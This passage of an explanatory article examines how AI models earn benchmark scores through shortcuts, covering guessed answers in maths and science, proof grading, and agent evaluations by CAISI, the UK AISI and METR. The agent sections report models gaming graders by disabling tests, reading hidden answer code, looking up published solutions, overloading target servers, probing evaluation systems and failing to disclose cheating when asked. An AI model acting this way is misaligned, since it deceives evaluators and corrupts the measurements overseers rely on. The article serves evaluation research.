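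Newer versions of a model mostly take fewer shortcuts. On a set of 289 items, the flagged share fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus improved from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7 and then went back up to 35.2% in version 4.8. (Each family had a different judge, so these figures can't be compared across families.)

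Ren and colleagues suspect that models skip the reasoning because of how they are trained. Developers often train models on problems with known answers and reward them when the final answer matches. Under such a reward, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and a correct guess gets the same reward as a derived answer. Ren and colleagues haven't run the training experiment that would test this conjecture.

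### A doubtful example: six consecutive primes

In one of the study's main examples, the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number N. It took the sixth root of N, about 200,162.3, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave N. Ren and colleagues say this solution fails all three of their tests, because a numerical search replaced a number-theoretic derivation and the model only checked that its candidate matched the product.

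The method is arguably sound, though. The sixth root of N is the geometric mean of the six primes, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. At least one prime must therefore be below 200,162.3 and at least one above. Since the primes are consecutive, only five runs are possible, from one prime below and five above to five below and one above, and the solver can multiply out all five.

The final check is also conclusive, unlike the thallium check, which left other salts possible. Every whole number greater than 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, so if six primes multiply to N, no other set of primes does. The solution therefore seems to meet Ren and colleagues' own conditions for trying candidates. Looking for factors near a root is an old method (Fermat looked for pairs of factors near the square root), and Ren and colleagues don't say in their account of the case what derivation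 they would have preferred. The only requirement is that the model actually carries out the primality tests and multiplications it reports.

It's unclear how many other flags are open to the same objection. Numerical search and enumeration make up only about 11% of the flagged solutions in the table of kinds, so most flags would remain even if every one of those were legitimate. Formula and answer guessing are easier to fault because they usually don't rule out other formulas or answers. But whether a step is the one being tested is a matter of opinion. Only one expert labelled each solution in the study's reference sample, so we don't know how often a second expert would have disagreed.

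### What happens when models are told not to use shortcuts

If a model could have derived the answers it guessed, forbidding guesses should make it derive them. Ren and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four versions of the instruction, using 1,008 solutions to competition and HLE problems for each. The "ban list" version lists the forbidden shortcuts. "Necessity" requires a proof that no other answer is possible. "Guardrail" explains how the solution will be graded and allows a complete enumeration where that is the intended method. "Pre-commit" tells the model to name its method before it starts, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and give up if any key step was a guess. All four allow the model to respond that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously.

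| Instruction | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Solutions flagged | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 34.7% | 22.3% | 0% |
| Ban list | 38.3% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Necessity | 37.6% | 34.1% | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Guardrail | 39.8% | 35.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Pre-commit | 33.3% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 22.5% |

With the first three instructions, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points while adjusted accuracy hardly changed. Ren and colleagues conclude that the lost points had mostly come from shortcuts, and that the models could not derive those answers instead. That seems right on average for these hard problems.

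With pre-commit, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, of which 4.8 were flagged answers and 3.4 were answers the judges would have accepted. Claude Opus 4.7's adjusted accuracy dropped the most, from 41.2% to 33.0%, while Gemini's barely changed. In physics, only 1.4 points of accuracy came from flagged answers, but adjusted accuracy still fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. An abstention therefore doesn't show that a model couldn't solve the problem, since it may have judged an acceptable solution too harshly. Most abstentions, however, replaced wrong answers, whose share of all solutions fell from 58.5% to 44.2%.

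A model that takes a shortcut may still be able to derive the answer. On competition mathematics, adjusted accuracy rose from 51.9% to 56.2% with the necessity instruction, so the models could derive some answers that they would otherwise have guessed. In competition chemistry it rose from 52.4% to 64.3%, but that is a difference of only five answers out of 42.

The fall in flagged solutions is also hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues built the instructions and the judges from the same expert labels, so the instructions describe the patterns the judges look for. A model could be flagged less often because it reasons differently, or because it writes up a guess to read like a derivation.

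### Grading the whole derivation

Another approach is to ask for a full proof and grade all of it, so that a lucky answer earns little. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) did this with the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of their release. Eleven models tried each problem four times, and former olympiad contestants graded each proof out of 7 points. The best model got 30% of the points and seven models got less than 5%, although such models already did about as well as top human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem.

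One of the problems shows how far apart an answer and a proof can be. It asks for which positive whole numbers k the expression

(1/(n+1)) × Σ C(n, i)^k, summed over i from 0 to n,

is a whole number for every positive whole number n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even. That quick calculation rules out all odd k and strongly suggests the right answer, which is that every even k works. An answer-only grader would give full credit at this point. The hard part is to prove that even k work for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on the problem.

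Petrov and colleagues often saw models generalise from small cases like this. They also found that models had a habit of boxing a final answer even when the problem called for a proof, which fits Ren and colleagues' suspicion about training. One model correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then boxed the number 2.

A few months later, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, graded both answers and derivations on the same problems. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 new olympiad-level problems that turn inequality proofs into questions with short answers. A simple problem of this type would be to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. Setting a = b = 1 shows that C can't be more than 2, and 2 is the right answer, but showing that 2 always works requires an argument about all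 a and b. An AI judge checked each final answer, and four others looked for conclusions drawn from example values, gaps in the logic, unjustified rounding and arithmetic errors. A solution had to pass all five checks.

On IneqMath, Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of the answers right, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 62.5% and 8.0%. Across 29 models, an average of 85% of solutions had a logical gap and 60% relied on example values. Later scores on the IneqMath leaderboard are higher, with GPT-5 getting 66.5% of answers right and 47.0% of its solutions passing. Ranking models by passing solutions instead of right answers changes the order more than in Ren and colleagues' study. Grok 4 has the highest answer accuracy, 76.0%, but only 8.0% of its solutions pass.

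These drops are much larger than those in Ren and colleagues' table, partly because they measure gaps and errors in solutions rather than the use of shortcuts. A solution can use the intended method and still contain an arithmetic mistake, while a shortcut such as a search can be carried out without error. Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step error checker on 226 correct solutions and found no errors in 15% of those that used a shortcut, but errors in 53% of those that didn't. The 65-point drop for Grok 3 mini therefore shows how rarely it wrote a complete proof, not what share of its answers came from shortcuts.

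Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), whose team shares several members with Ren and colleagues', report a much lower figure in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*. They wrote 150 problems, listed the essential steps for each, and had an AI judge score the solutions of 14 models from 0 to 10. Of 996 solutions with the right answer, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less. The authors call these lucky guesses, but the label is unreliable because the score subtracts up to 3 points if a solution is longer or shorter than the reference, and up to 5 more for an early error. The length penalty reaches its maximum once the number of steps differs by about half. A fifteen-step solution to a ten-step problem with one mistake in its first step would score about 1.3, even if the other fourteen steps were fine.

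Since their near-total failure in 2025, the best models have become much better at writing proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, reports that GPT-5.5 got 98.2% of the points on the 2026 USAMO, with people reviewing all the grades. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (July 2026) reports that models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got the first perfect scores by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

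Models still differ widely, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on MathArena's short-answer problems (85.8% to 82.3%) but much lower on the USAMO proofs (74.4% to 95.2%). The two sets of scores come from different problems, and the USAMO has only six, so the exact gap means little.

Another MathArena test asks models to prove false statements, made by altering results from recent research papers. GPT-5.5 spotted the problem or declined to give a proof in 71.7% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 16.2%. Even a model that earns most of the points on olympiad proofs may readily write something that looks like a proof of a false claim.

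### Proofs that a computer can check

Proof assistants such as Lean remove the need to trust a reader's judgement about each step. The problem is a precise statement in a formal language, and the model has to write a proof in the same language. A program then checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. It rejects the proof if a step is missing or is supported only by a few examples. A model may still guess the answer first, but it gets no credit until it proves the guess.

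The formal statement still has to mean the same thing as the original problem. MathArena has an expert check each statement and uses a tool that stops models from changing its meaning through tricks in the Lean language.

Formal proof is also harder than ordinary proof, so a low score may reflect trouble with Lean more than poor reasoning. GPT-5.5 proved only 7 of MathArena's 41 formal research problems (17.1%), some of which may need thousands of lines of code. When the IneqMath team translated its inequalities into Lean in 2025, the best specialised prover solved 14.0% with 32 attempts at each. For physics and chemistry problems, someone also has to decide which facts about the world the proof may assume.

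A valid proof may also bypass the ability the item was written to test. For example, the invented question from the beginning asks how many numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. Lean would accept a proof that checks all hundred numbers one at a time. That proof would show that the answer is 47 without any reasoning about overlapping sets.

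## What happens to scores when an AI agent finds the answer or exploits the grader?

In the tests described so far, the model only writes text. A test of an AI agent also gives the model a computer and tools such as a command line, sometimes with internet access. The model runs a command, reads the result and runs another, often for dozens of steps, until it submits its work. An automatic grader then checks the outcome, for example by running a set of tests on the code that the model changed.

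An AI agent can take a shortcut by searching for the answer, whereas a model answering a multiple-choice question can exploit only the clues in the question and what it remembers. Many agent benchmarks consist of old software bugs or hacking contests with published solutions. In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed its own past evaluations. It wrote in the review's *Background* section that an agent that can write and run code also has many more unintended ways to solve a task.

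Agents can also exploit the grader, because it usually checks a proxy for the task. For example, an evaluator wants the agent to fix a bug, but the grader can only check whether the tests pass, and some changes pass the tests without fixing anything.

A web search appears in the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, so evaluators can find it if they look. A lucky guess is harder to detect because it may leave no mark on a written solution.

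### Published solutions and loopholes in the grader

CAISI used an AI tool to search its past transcripts for shortcuts, and people confirmed every successful case. Hamin and Edelman sort the cases into solution contamination, where the agent looks up or comes across the solution during the test, and grader gaming, where the agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing what the task was for.

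| Benchmark | Intended task | What some agents did | Category | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by solving a hacking puzzle | Found the string or a walkthrough online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real fault in open-source software | Read a later version of the software that contained the fix | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
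| SWE-bench Verified | Same | Disabled a check or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Attack a server through a known weakness | Overloaded the server instead | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The rates are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed some cases. CAISI collected the logs for other purposes, and the models and number of attempts differed between benchmarks, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

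Writing new items stops a model from recalling answers, but it doesn't always prevent solution contamination, because solutions may be published before someone runs the test. Answers can also leak from inside the test, as when agents found a Cybench answer in a configuration file accidentally left within their reach. Lookups can affect scores much more than the rates above suggest. According to CAISI, the performance of models with search tools fell by about 15% when the evaluator Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

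The overall rates were below 1%, but they differed between models, so they affected some scores more than others. CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, or 2,490 runs, and found seven successes of the kinds in the table. Five were by OpenAI's o4-mini and accounted for 1.0 percentage point of its score. The other two were by o3 and accounted for 0.4 points. The other three models had none. On Cybench, GPT-5 got three answers from the web and o3 got one, while CAISI found no such success for nine other models. o3 and GPT-5 were among the newest and most capable models in that group.

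CVE-Bench was much easier to exploit. Its grader checks the server for an effect, such as becoming unresponsive, which an agent can sometimes cause without using the vulnerability the task targets. Five models from two companies did this. Several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, which suggests that the design of those tasks mattered more than the tendencies of any one model.

CAISI's version of the benchmark has only 15 tasks, and at least three of them had loopholes that several models found. A model that used all three loopholes could gain up to 20 percentage points over an equally able model that tried only the intended attack and failed. CAISI makes the general complaint that loopholes penalise the models that keep closest to what the evaluator wanted.

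The 4.8% is also a share of all runs, including failures, so loopholes must account for a larger share of the successes. For a hypothetical example, if the models had solved 25% of the tasks, about a fifth of their successes would have come from loopholes.

Unsuccessful attempts were far more common. CAISI checked 14 models' Cybench runs and found that every model had tried to guess the secret string at least once. Some guessed in most of their runs, but no guess was right. All five models in the SWE-bench Verified runs edited the tests at least once, but this didn't raise their scores because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

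### How often models try

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking tasks in which a model must find a secret string inside a simulated computer system. The model is supposed to break into things, but only within a stated scope. Leaving that scope or breaking an explicit rule counts as cheating, a label that doesn't imply the model meant to deceive anyone.

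The UK's AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in runs of five models, none of which had been told to cheat. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-5.4's rate corresponds to 67 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

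With 475 runs per model, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, or somewhat more if the runs include repeated attempts at the same tasks. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real and roughly 2 to 10 points wide, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the evaluation software for the solution. Some runs included more than one of these behaviours. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI reports no damage or leak.

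These percentages don't show how much cheating raised the models' scores. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation the institute publishes, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in the results. This takes time, and someone has to do it before anyone can rely on the score. Asking the models whether they cheated is no substitute, because their answers often didn't disclose it.

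It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no such trend among the five models it tested, and thinks that training methods matter more than capability alone. CAISI, however, cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to pass without cheating. They found that more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings may be right, because AISI counted attempts to cheat on tasks that were mostly solvable, while the impossible benchmarks measured what models do once honest methods have failed. More capable models have more ways to succeed by cheating on such tasks.

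The newest models differ from one another far more than AISI's five did. The security startup Gray Swan has a 25-scenario benchmark that measures how often agents exploit flaws in a test instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the high end, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Two models with the same score on a benchmark with loopholes could therefore have earned it in very different ways. But the scenarios were designed to study this behaviour, so the rates don't measure how much of an ordinary score comes from cheating.

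### GPT-5.6 Sol: one set of runs, three results

Cheating affected a published measurement most visibly in June 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before its release. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less time.

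METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation arrives at the figure. Skilled professionals first attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six separate runs at each task. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t = h, the formula gives p = 1/2.

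GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, measured by how long people take. That success rate is an average over quite different tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the version GPT-5.6 Sol took, increased the number of tasks to 228 and changed or removed some of the old ones, partly because they were easy to exploit. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had to estimate the human time for 26 of those instead of measuring it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out that just five are meant to take 16 hours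 or longer. At six runs per task, all the direct evidence on tasks of that length comes from about 30 runs, and METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR detected rule-breaking shortcuts, which it calls cheating, more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. On another, it accessed hidden code that described the expected answer. METR doesn't attribute the higher rate to the model alone, since prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

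METR normally marks such runs as failures. It also calculated what would happen if it left them out or accepted them as successes:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first estimate is about a day and a half of human work, and the last is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. All three come from the same runs, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Each is based on a different assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut, which the runs don't show.

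An invented example shows how scoring a few long tasks differently can have such a large effect. Suppose a model succeeds on 85% of one-hour tasks and, with cheating marked as failure, on 60% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points falls to 50% at about 15 hours. If accepting the cheating runs raises success on the eight-hour tasks to 75%, the curve flattens and reaches 50% at about 290 hours. The 15-point increase multiplies the horizon by about 19 and puts it far beyond the eight-hour tasks, the longest in the example.

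Excluding the cheating runs, however, can leave too little data for a precise estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on several of the long tasks that no usable runs remained for them. Those tasks were among the most informative for estimating a long horizon, so the interval became extremely wide, with an upper end of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The choice also changes how GPT-5.6 Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, it would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. It would also be behind Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had put at 16 hours or more. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. The interval under METR's standard rule is 5 to 40 hours, which includes 16, so that rule doesn't establish which of Sol and Mythos Preview is ahead.

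METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and that it couldn't fully automate AI research. That is reasonable, but those scores could also include shortcuts. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating on tasks and of fabricated research results in the model's documentation. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

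METR has since published a new evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. Longer tasks should reduce the need to extend the curve beyond the data, but METR still needs a rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats.

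Some of the open-ended tasks don't use automatic grading. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. An empty submission is less likely to satisfy a person who reads it than to pass a set of automated tests, but human grading takes much more time.

### AGORA: an audit that found no shortcuts

Shortcuts aren't inevitable in tests of agents. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 362 questions about eight large collections of workplace documents, such as official reports and statistical yearbooks. The agent has to find figures in several files, reconcile their units and definitions, and calculate a single number. Of the eight models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did best, answering 59.4% and 54.7% of the questions correctly.

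These two models produced 413 correct runs, 215 from Gemini and 198 from GPT-5.5. Guo and colleagues read all of them and found none where the model had read the answer directly or reached it without the intended reasoning. They also searched the commands in all 724 of the two models' runs and found that no successful run had opened a file containing reference answers, grading information or other models' results. A few runs searched the whole machine, but they all ended in wrong answers.

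One question asked for a growth rate, and only GPT-5.5 got it right. It wrote a program that kept track of the table headings, left out incomplete years, and calculated 51%. Some of the other models gave 151% because they reported the later value as a percentage of the earlier one instead of the percentage increase.

Guo and colleagues offer two further arguments, which are weaker than the reading itself. First, no model solved 56 of the questions, and at most two models solved 172, which would be odd if one shortcut worked everywhere. A particular question could still have a shortcut. Second, correct runs took a median of 12 tool calls for GPT-5.5 and 34 for Gemini, which is more than looking up an answer should take, but a long search can still end in a guess.

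If the 413 runs are treated as a random sample, finding no cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. The audit therefore doesn't clearly show that AGORA has a lower rate than the benchmarks with the lowest rates in CAISI's review. At Cybench's rate of 0.3% of all runs, 724 runs would contain about two successful shortcuts on average, and would contain none about one time in nine. At CVE-Bench's rate of 4.8%, they would contain about 35, which a team reading every correct run would be very unlikely to miss.

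AGORA's design probably explains much of the difference from CVE-Bench. The agents have no internet access, and the grader only compares one number with the reference answer, so there are no tests to edit and no server to overload. Before the audit, Guo and colleagues had also removed questions that a model could answer without the documents and rewritten questions whose wording led to the evidence within one or two searches.

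Not every benchmark can copy these precautions, because a programming task needs a way to run code and tests, and a hacking task has to let the agent attack something. AISI caught GPT-5.5 attempting to cheat in 11.4% of its hacking runs, while the audit of AGORA found no shortcut behind any of the model's 198 correct answers.

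## Is an unintended method a fault in the answer?

Hardly anyone would defend the score of an agent that broke the rules by reading the answer key. But most of the shortcuts in the puzzle and science tests were permitted. The prompt asked o3 for a rule that explains the demonstrations, and a rule about colour codes sometimes explains them as well as one about objects.

Some people would say that nothing is wrong with such a rule if it works. A solver may find a sound method that the test designers didn't intend and a judge rejects, as arguably happened with the six consecutive primes. Beger and colleagues don't consider correct-unintended rules incorrect either, and they add that people sometimes want systems to reason in non-humanlike ways, for example to find new patterns in protein sequences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a bias in which people dismiss a capacity because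 a model doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way, or hold models to standards that humans wouldn't meet.

The opposing view is that people use a score as evidence of an ability, and that it is good evidence only if the ability produced the answers. Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), give the example of a student who passes a test by cheating. Shortcuts also tend to fail when conditions change, as the word-overlap rule did in language inference.

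These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the answer and the other is about what someone concludes from the score.

### Validity in educational testing

People who design tests for schools and employers have argued about such conclusions for decades. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the definition in the US professional standards, under which validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". By this definition, a test is valid only for a particular interpretation and use of its scores. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), adds that scores depend on who takes the test as well as on the items. So even if a mathematics exam measures ability well in teenagers, someone still has to show that it does so in language models.

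Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that more ambitious claims need more support. Kane breaks the path from answers to a claim into steps, which the Center for Assessment's *Recommendations to Support the Validity of Claims in NGSS Assessment (Part 2)* lists as scoring, generalisation and extrapolation. A shortcut can pass the first two steps and fail the third, as an invented example shows.

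Suppose a company tests a model on 200 customer emails, half of them complaints, and the model labels 190 correctly by checking for an order number. The company's web form asks for one when a customer complains, so 95 of the 100 complaints contain an order number, but only 5 of the other 100 emails do.

- Scoring: the model labelled 95% of these emails correctly. This is true whatever method it used.
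- Generalisation: it will label about 95% of similar emails from the same form correctly, with a margin of error of about 3 points. This is also well supported.
- Extrapolation: it can tell when a customer is complaining. This is false. At another company, where every email has an order number, the model would label everything a complaint and be right only half the time.

The score is therefore evidence that the system completes these tasks, but not that it has this ability. If a second model got 95% by understanding the emails, its score would support both claims.

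Messick calls this problem construct-irrelevant easiness, where the "construct" is the ability a test is meant to measure. Some test takers get the right answer through a stray clue or because they already know the material, so their scores are too high. One of Messick's examples is a sight-reading exam in which the musician happens to have practised the piece. The musician plays it well, but the examiner learns little about their sight-reading. Messick also describes construct-irrelevant difficulty, as when a science test uses such hard language that poor readers fail questions they understand. The models seem to have had a similar difficulty with the ConceptARC pictures, since they often found the intended rule but misread the grid.

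Messick makes an exception that supports those who defend shortcuts that work. If an employer only wants to predict who will do well in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge, the test can depend on both. By the same reasoning, the first company can keep using its model, at least until it changes the form.

People can also disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick calls the question "tricky and contentious". He points out that skill in communicating mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but relevant to a broader test of what US teachers called "mathematical power". The same disagreement could arise over a model that finds the right bound for an inequality but can't write a complete proof.

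*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) disputes the view that validity belongs to interpretations. It proposes that a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. This makes validity a property of the test, but shortcuts still undermine it, because the order numbers produced the model's 95%. The definition also raises a difficult question for many AI benchmarks, which is whether "reasoning" is a single attribute that models have more or less of.

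Messick wanted evidence that test takers use the processes a test is supposed to sample, and suggested having them think aloud or recording their eye movements and response times. Process-level analysis applies this old idea to AI models. The labels it produces also need validation. *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (2026) makes this argument about AI models that grade how other models think.

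### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Strange behaviour doesn't always mean that an ability is missing. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists show them puppet shows, they stare longer at objects that seem to float. They apparently know that things fall but have poor control of their hands. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

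Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer, mostly using studies of image recognition:

- Give the machine human limits. Researchers can make a network mistake a cat for a dog by changing the picture in ways people can't see. When they required the change to work through a simulated human retina, people who saw the picture briefly tended to see a dog too.
- Give people the machine's limits. A network called an abstract pattern a "crossword puzzle", but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the network more often than chance. (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the original analysis, although its own re-analysis also finds some agreement above chance.)
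- Fit the task to each. People recognise an object from a small piece of a picture until the piece shrinks past a certain size, when their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but they had been tested on pieces chosen for people. With pieces chosen for networks, they showed the same sudden drop.

Another of Firestone's examples closely resembles a shortcut. Given a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, many networks answered "elephant" because they went by texture, which works well on ordinary photographs. When researchers trained networks on pictures where texture didn't help, the networks learned to go by shape. Firestone concludes that networks could classify by shape all along but didn't until their environment encouraged it. That seems right about this type of network, but a benchmark score describes one particular trained model, and the result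 doesn't show that the original networks had an unused ability to recognise shapes.

Firestone's second suggestion applies directly to ConceptARC, since people might also take shortcuts if they got the same digit grids as the models. If people relied on digit order as often as o3 did, the models would no longer look unusual, and the format would be responsible for much of the shortcut use. But Beger and colleagues' main point would stand, because a high score on the digit version would still be weak evidence that a solver, whether a person or a model, understands "above and below".

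Critics can also compare machines with an idealised human, a bias that Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. The ConceptARC study by Beger and colleagues partly avoids this by using rules that real people wrote, some of which were unintended or incorrect. Millière and Rathkopf describe another bias, in which researchers use the difference between performance and competence to discount models' good scores but almost never to excuse their bad ones. The ConceptARC study avoids this too, because it uses the difference for both purposes.

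### Can new items settle which methods count?

One way to end the argument without a theory of how a mind should work would be to accept any method that keeps working on new items. This standard rejects the rules about colour codes, which fail when someone swaps two colours, but accepts unusual methods that keep working.

The result depends on which new items people choose, though, and that choice reflects what they already think the ability includes. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries and contains the answer to every three-digit multiplication problem, but it has no answer for 1,234 × 5,678. Whether the table passes depends on whether the new items include longer numbers, and people would include them only because they already think that someone who can multiply should be able to handle them.

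*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that is bad at arithmetic with large numbers could therefore do well on each year's new exam.

Failure on new items is also imperfect evidence that a method was a shortcut. Someone who knows long multiplication will sometimes make mistakes on ten-digit numbers. Firestone notes that native speakers, although they know the grammar, lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory.

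The hardest case is a shortcut that works on every item the model will ever be given. If the company never changes its form and never uses the model elsewhere, checking for order numbers does no harm, and neither does the false belief that the model recognises complaints. But people can rarely know in advance that a shortcut will keep working. Assuming that it will may be reasonable for a narrow job with stable inputs, but not for a benchmark of general reasoning, because people use those scores to predict how a model will do on problems that nobody has written yet.

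Nwadike and colleagues suggest checking the steps instead. They accept that most reasoning problems have many possible solutions, and call a line of reasoning valid if each step is correct by the rules of the field and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. This test works well in mathematics, where it would accept a complete search, such as the one for six consecutive primes, and reject a guess that only fits the data.

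Visual puzzles are more difficult because two or three demonstrations never prove a rule. "Remove the top and bottom objects" and "remove the two smallest objects" can both fit every demonstration. ARC therefore assumes that a simple combination of basic ideas, such as objects and positions, is a better description than a complicated one. But simplicity depends partly on the input, and comparing digits is simple for a solver that receives digits. Ultimately, the intended rule is preferred because Chollet wanted the test to support a claim about a "humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". Using a rule that people would find bizarre counts against that claim, but it hardly matters if the claim is only that a model can solve grid puzzles.

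### How often benchmarks define what they measure

This approach requires benchmark designers to state clearly what they want to measure, and many don't. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

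Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and the reviewers counted even weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the benchmark's design better captured what users want. 81.3% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a reference, which doesn't show how the model reached its answer. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

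These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same sample of 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and those may be better or worse. The general picture doesn't seem to have changed much since then, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) still describes construct validity as getting limited attention in AI evaluation. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) traces part of the problem to a difference between fields. Social scientists worry about whether a test captures an abstract concept, while computer scientists tend to prefer quantities they can easily count, such as correct answers on an exam.

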